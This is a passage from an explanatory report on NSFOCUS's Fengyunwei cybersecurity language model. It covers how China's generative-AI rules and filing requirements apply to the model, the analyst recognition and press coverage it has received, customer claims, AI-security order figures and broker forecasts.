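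Even where the Measures don't apply, a customer that feeds logs to the model still has to follow China's data-security and personal-information laws.

#### NSFOCUS analysts working for clients

At the Eagle Eye centre, NSFOCUS uses the model to judge its clients' alerts and sends them verdicts, reports and responses. Article 2 exempts companies that "apply" generative AI without serving the public, and the exemption seems to apply here because contracted clients don't seem to be the public. This reading is fairly safe when an analyst checks the output before it leaves the centre. It is a little less safe when the software writes to the client directly, because the client then receives generated text from an outside provider. Even then, the client is an organisation with a contract, and nothing in Article 2 suggests that automation alone makes it a member of the public.

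#### A service that also calls DeepSeek

Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek is on the official list. A company can therefore register a public service with Article 17 attributes instead of filing it, if the service is built on DeepSeek alone and accesses it through its API.

NSFOCUS also pairs Fengyunwei with DeepSeek. If a public service used both models, DeepSeek's filing would probably not cover Fengyunwei's answers, since the regulators would have assessed only DeepSeek. It is also uncertain whether a downloaded copy of DeepSeek counts as a filed model. Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) describes registration as being for services that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means". This could include an unchanged copy on the company's own servers, but it is harder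 to apply to a copy the company has retrained, which may behave differently from the model the regulators tested. A system that only a customer's own staff can use remains exempt however many models it contains.

### What a filing would and would not establish

A filing number for Fengyunwei would show that NSFOCUS had completed the official review for a particular service. Filing is formally different from licensing, which Article 23 covers separately, but in practice it works much like permission to launch because the authorities test the service and can reject it. The filing wouldn't authorise everything a customer might do with the model, such as running a penetration test on someone else's network.

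Passing the review would also be some evidence of content safety, because the service would have shown the reviewers reasonable control over prohibited material. Article 4 prohibits output that incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains violence, pornography or false and harmful information, and it requires steps to prevent discrimination. A buyer could learn little from a filing number alone about how the service handles requests for working attack code.

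Under Article 19, the authorities may require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works. NSFOCUS has published little of this information for Fengyunwei, and a service filing wouldn't necessarily make it public. An algorithm filing would at least add a short public description of the method.

Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. This duty is general, and the filing materials that the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau lists don't include a test set of security alerts with known answers. A reviewer could find that a model refuses every prohibited request without learning whether it can distinguish an attack from a harmless login.

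DeepSeek's service passed the official review, but in NSFOCUS's own test DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless alerts. The rival security company QAX makes no promise of accuracy in its *模型备案提示说明* ("model filing notice") for QAX-GPT, whose core function is judging threats. QAX tells customers that the output is for reference only, that they should verify it and not rely on it as a professional basis, and that they bear the consequences of acting on it.

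## How analysts, the press and investors received it

Several research firms have mentioned Fengyunwei or NSFOCUS in their reports, and one gave the company an award partly for the model. No outside body is known to have published a test of it. Customers have bought the product, but NSFOCUS doesn't disclose the revenue from it. In December 2026 the company told investors that its whole AI security business was still small.

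### What recognition can show about a product

A mention in an analyst's report shows that the analyst knew of a product or company and thought it a useful example, but the analyst may never have used the product. An award involves a judgement, so its value depends on the criteria. Many business awards are given for strategy or growth, and a company can do well on both with an average product.

A comparative test, which counts the errors several products make on the same material, is the most direct evidence of quality. The only published one for Fengyunwei is NSFOCUS's own test against DeepSeek-R1. A sale shows that a customer thought the product worth paying for, but it is weaker evidence when the model is part of a larger package, because the customer may have wanted the rest of the package or kept its usual supplier.

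### Analyst mentions and awards

The first mention that NSFOCUS advertised came from Gartner, a research and consulting firm. According to NSFOCUS's promotional article *NSFGPT*, Gartner cited the model as evidence in a report of 23 October 2023 on generative AI and Chinese security teams. NSFOCUS summarises the uses of AI that Gartner discussed, such as finding flaws in source code and writing detection rules, and adds that its model suits them well. NSFOCUS doesn't quote what Gartner wrote about the model or explain why Gartner chose it. The report came out seven weeks after China Daily covered the launch, so there had been little time to collect results from customers. NSFOCUS also reprints a disclaimer that Gartner endorses no vendor or product.

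In July 2024, NSFOCUS (2024) announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai had included its work in a collection of case studies. The entry described a use of the model in security operations. The announcement includes neither selection criteria nor measured results. Inclusion in the collection is closer to a mention than an award, although the announcement's headline calls NSFOCUS a "leading innovator".

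In November 2025, Frost & Sullivan (2025), another research and consulting firm, gave NSFOCUS an award for "competitive strategy leadership" in AI-driven security operations. It judged how effective the company's strategy was and how well NSFOCUS carried it out. It used interviews, analysis and secondary research, and describes no product test. The award went to the company, although an analyst at the firm praised NSFGPT and ISOP by name.

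Frost & Sullivan's press release also credits NSFGPT with 97% noise reduction and response times under 30 minutes, but doesn't say who measured them. Its figure for automatic responses matches the one NSFOCUS claimed at launch three months earlier. The performance figures probably came from NSFOCUS, so a buyer shouldn't treat them as independent measurements. In August 2026, NSFOCUS announced the same type of award for its products that defend against denial-of-service attacks, a separate line of business.

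According to a promotional summary on 新浪科技, IDC's roadmap of October 2026 placed 24 AI security technologies on an adoption curve and listed recommended vendors for them. NSFOCUS appears under 12 of the technologies, more than any other security company. IDC rated each technology on its stage and speed of adoption, risk, market interest and time to maturity, but did not score products. The summary doesn't explain how IDC chose the vendors.

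The category closest to Fengyunwei is language models specialised in cybersecurity. The other 11 include AI penetration testing, threat hunting, email security and "security digital employees". Some of these technologies are far from mature. IDC expects slow adoption, high risk and four to five years of market development for AI platforms that actively look for threats and plan defences. A listing in that category shows that IDC associates NSFOCUS with the technology, but customers may have little experience using it.

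NSFOCUS has also publicised weaker connections to the research firm Forrester. It said it was included in Forrester's October 2025 report on China's AI agents. In June 2026, NSFOCUS (2026) announced that Forrester had interviewed it for a report on cloud security, though an interview shows only that Forrester wanted to hear from the company.

### Press coverage and customer accounts

China Daily's September 2023 launch report took all its information about the model from NSFOCUS. It quoted the company's Ye Xiaohu and two outside experts, neither of whom assessed the model. Tan Jianrong of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed the spread of generative AI and its risks, and Liu Quan of the China Center for Information Industry Development discussed AI and data security in general. The report cites no customers or test results.

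Much of the later coverage is text written by the company. On 25 August 2026, 中华网's *绿盟科技发布2026半年报* (2026) and 中金在线's *绿盟科技发布2026半年报* (2026) carried the same account of the company's half-year results, so finding a figure on both sites doesn't confirm it.

Most of the rest is stock-market news. The Securities Times (证券时报) ran short items on heavy trading in NSFOCUS shares, rises in the share price by the 20% daily limit, and an AI subsidiary that the company set up in July 2026. Some of the financial coverage is careless. In September 2026, for example, the site 中财网 attributed the company's 2026 half-year figures to its 2024 report.

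General news searches found no independent review of Fengyunwei, no named customer's account of using it, and no published criticism of its performance. Such material could exist in procurement files, trade forums or reports that only paying clients can read. Banks and ministries have good reasons not to discuss their defences in public, so their silence isn't evidence that the product works badly.

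NSFOCUS's (绿盟科技) half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), mentions a national cybersecurity regulator that bought Fengyunwei together with ISOP, and a very large state energy company that installed it widely. It also lists China's three big telecoms groups as users, the only customers a reader can easily identify.

These cases are evidence of sales to demanding customers, but the reported results are hard to check. NSFOCUS claims that Fengyunwei handles more than 80% of alerts on its own in the telecoms sector, and that in finance it has cut the time taken to deal with threats by 72% and the rate of missed attacks by 91%. The company's earlier claims left out missed attacks, but the 91% figure means little without the starting rate, which could have fallen from 20% to 1.8% or from 1% to 0.09%.

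Two large organisations that might have commented as customers sent speakers to NSFOCUS's October 2026 conference. Jin Haimin of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China described the bank's own AI tools for auditing code, detecting attacks and testing defences. Zhang Yunyong of China Unicom, one of the three telecoms groups, spoke about the history of network security and the danger of authorised systems doing harm. 中华网 doesn't connect either talk with Fengyunwei.

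### Orders, revenue and the December notice

Over 1 and 2 December 2026, NSFOCUS shares gained 30.36 percentage points more than the market. The rise triggered a stock-exchange notice, in which the company said its AI security business was at an early stage and brought in a small share of revenue. It expected no major effect on current results. Yicai (第一财经), a business news outlet, also reported the company's warning about fast technical change and fierce competition.

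According to the fuller account on 新浪网, the business was still going through "commercial validation" (商业化验证), and progress depended partly on project schedules and on when customers accepted the finished work. Yet in its half-year report in August, NSFOCUS had written that AI security had already moved from technical validation to commercial deployment at scale. A company has reason to sound confident in a half-year report and cautious in a notice about a share-price jump, so the order figures are a better guide than either description.

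NSFOCUS received 117 million yuan of AI security orders in the first half of 2026. 金融界 reported this figure in an AI-written article, and the company's half-year report confirms it. The total covers both Fengyunwei and Qingfengwei, and NSFOCUS doesn't give separate figures for them. Telecoms made up about 40% of the AI security business and finance about 30%. *2026 年有望迎经营拐点* (郭 and 范, 2026), a Huatai Securities note, gives a figure of 145 million yuan for AI security orders in 2025.

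| Period | AI security orders (million yuan) | Company revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 145 | 2,541 | 45 |
| First half of 2026 | 117 | 813 | 129 |
| First three quarters of 2026 | – | 1,298 | 183 |

An order is a customer's commitment to buy. The supplier generally records the revenue when it delivers, and in project work often only after the customer accepts the result, so some orders do not become revenue until a later year. NSFOCUS reported that AI security orders in its telecoms business more than quadrupled in the first half of 2026, but that delayed investment and stronger competition made it harder to turn telecoms orders into revenue.

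The orders for 2025 equalled 5.7% of that year's revenue. The ratio rose to 14% for the first half of 2026, but this overstates their importance because about half of the company's 2025 revenue came in the fourth quarter. If orders continued at the same pace all year, they would equal roughly 8% of the revenue Huatai forecasts for 2026. These figures fit the company's statement that AI security is a small part of its sales, and Fengyunwei a smaller one.

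AI orders have not yet produced much growth for NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) as a whole. Revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 rose only 1.41% from a year earlier. The loss for those nine months shrank by 6.71%, but the third-quarter loss more than doubled, from 25 million to 54 million yuan. The company had already reduced its annual loss from 977 million yuan in 2023 to 45 million in 2025. Some of that improvement came from cuts in spending on sales, administration and research in 2025.

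### The brokers' case and the doubts

Brokers mostly expect NSFOCUS to recover. In April 2026, 郭 and 范 kept their "overweight" rating, meaning they expected its shares to do better than the market. They cited lower costs, stronger cash flow, 15% growth in security services and new business such as AI security. Their performance figures for Fengyunwei are NSFOCUS's own claims.

They also write that a "Fengyunwei large-model security protection system" passed the internet regulator's algorithm filing, but they give no filing number. The name sounds more like a Qingfengwei product. Even if the statement is correct, an algorithm filing is less extensive than the service filing.

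The same analysts cut their 2026 profit forecast by 29%, to 133 million yuan, and their target price from 11.18 to 10.18 yuan. They set the target by applying the average price-to-sales ratio of three listed rivals to NSFOCUS's expected revenue, so it includes no separate estimate of Fengyunwei's value. Their forecast now looks difficult to reach. NSFOCUS would need fourth-quarter revenue of about 1,547 million yuan, up 23% from the same quarter of 2025, and a profit of about 316 million yuan, more than twice the 151 million it made in that quarter.

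Other brokers gave AI more weight in their assessments. One, unnamed in 中财网's September summary, expected the AI orders to become revenue as NSFOCUS completed projects, and set a share-price target of 13.19 yuan. In another note, which 中财网 summarised in August, a broker interpreted a 75% rise in sales of third-party products and services as a sign that the market accepted the company's new business model. These are other companies' goods, so their growth is poor evidence that the market accepted Fengyunwei. An August note that 中财网 covered forecast a 2026 profit of 29 million yuan, less than a quarter of Huatai's figure.

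By November, according to 中财网's *绿盟科技AI安全加速落地 智慧安全4.0驱动盈利拐点* (2026), a broker had trimmed its forecasts slightly but still expected faster conversion of AI orders. The broker also cited a Gartner report that named NSFOCUS as a sample vendor in 11 technologies. The same article reports that gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell by 6.28 percentage points to 54.09% in the first three quarters.

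Investors were more optimistic than these brokers had been. The shares closed at 14.49 yuan on 3 December, the day after the notice, which was 42% above Huatai's April target and 10% above the September target. Long-term growth could justify some of this optimism. IDC expects China's AI security market to reach 34 billion yuan in 2030, according to 金融界, but that forecast doesn't show how much of the market NSFOCUS will win.

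Gao Zhengyang, a researcher at Sushang Bank quoted by 金融界, thinks NSFOCUS's established customers and experience will help it sell AI products, but that its traditional project-based delivery may slow the transition. If engineers must connect Fengyunwei to each customer's devices and adjust it to local logs, more sales will require more staff. A standard product or subscription would be easier to expand, though it might not suit customers with unusual systems as well.

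Weak demand affects the whole industry. *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of NSFOCUS's rival QAX (奇安信), describes customer budget cuts, delayed projects and intense price competition. Customers with little money prefer maintaining existing systems to starting new projects. This could help Fengyunwei where NSFOCUS can add it to an existing ISOP installation, but hurt it where a customer would need a new platform.

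Rival models include QAX-GPT, Anbotong's Luban (鲁班) and a foundation model that Venustech is building with China Mobile's Jiutian, according to 中华网's *启明星辰：上半年扣非后净利润同比增136.77% “AI+安全”全栈创新* (2026). Venustech also sells "digital employees", so NSFOCUS is not the only company to move from a model to agents that do security jobs.

The companies' AI sales are hard to compare, partly because NSFOCUS publishes only orders, not revenue. Topsec, another rival, had more than 91 million yuan of AI security revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 中财网. The category can also be very broad. When a regulator asked Anbotong (安博通) what made up its 375 million yuan of "security AI" revenue in 2025, the company replied that the business included hardware components and building computing infrastructure as well as software.
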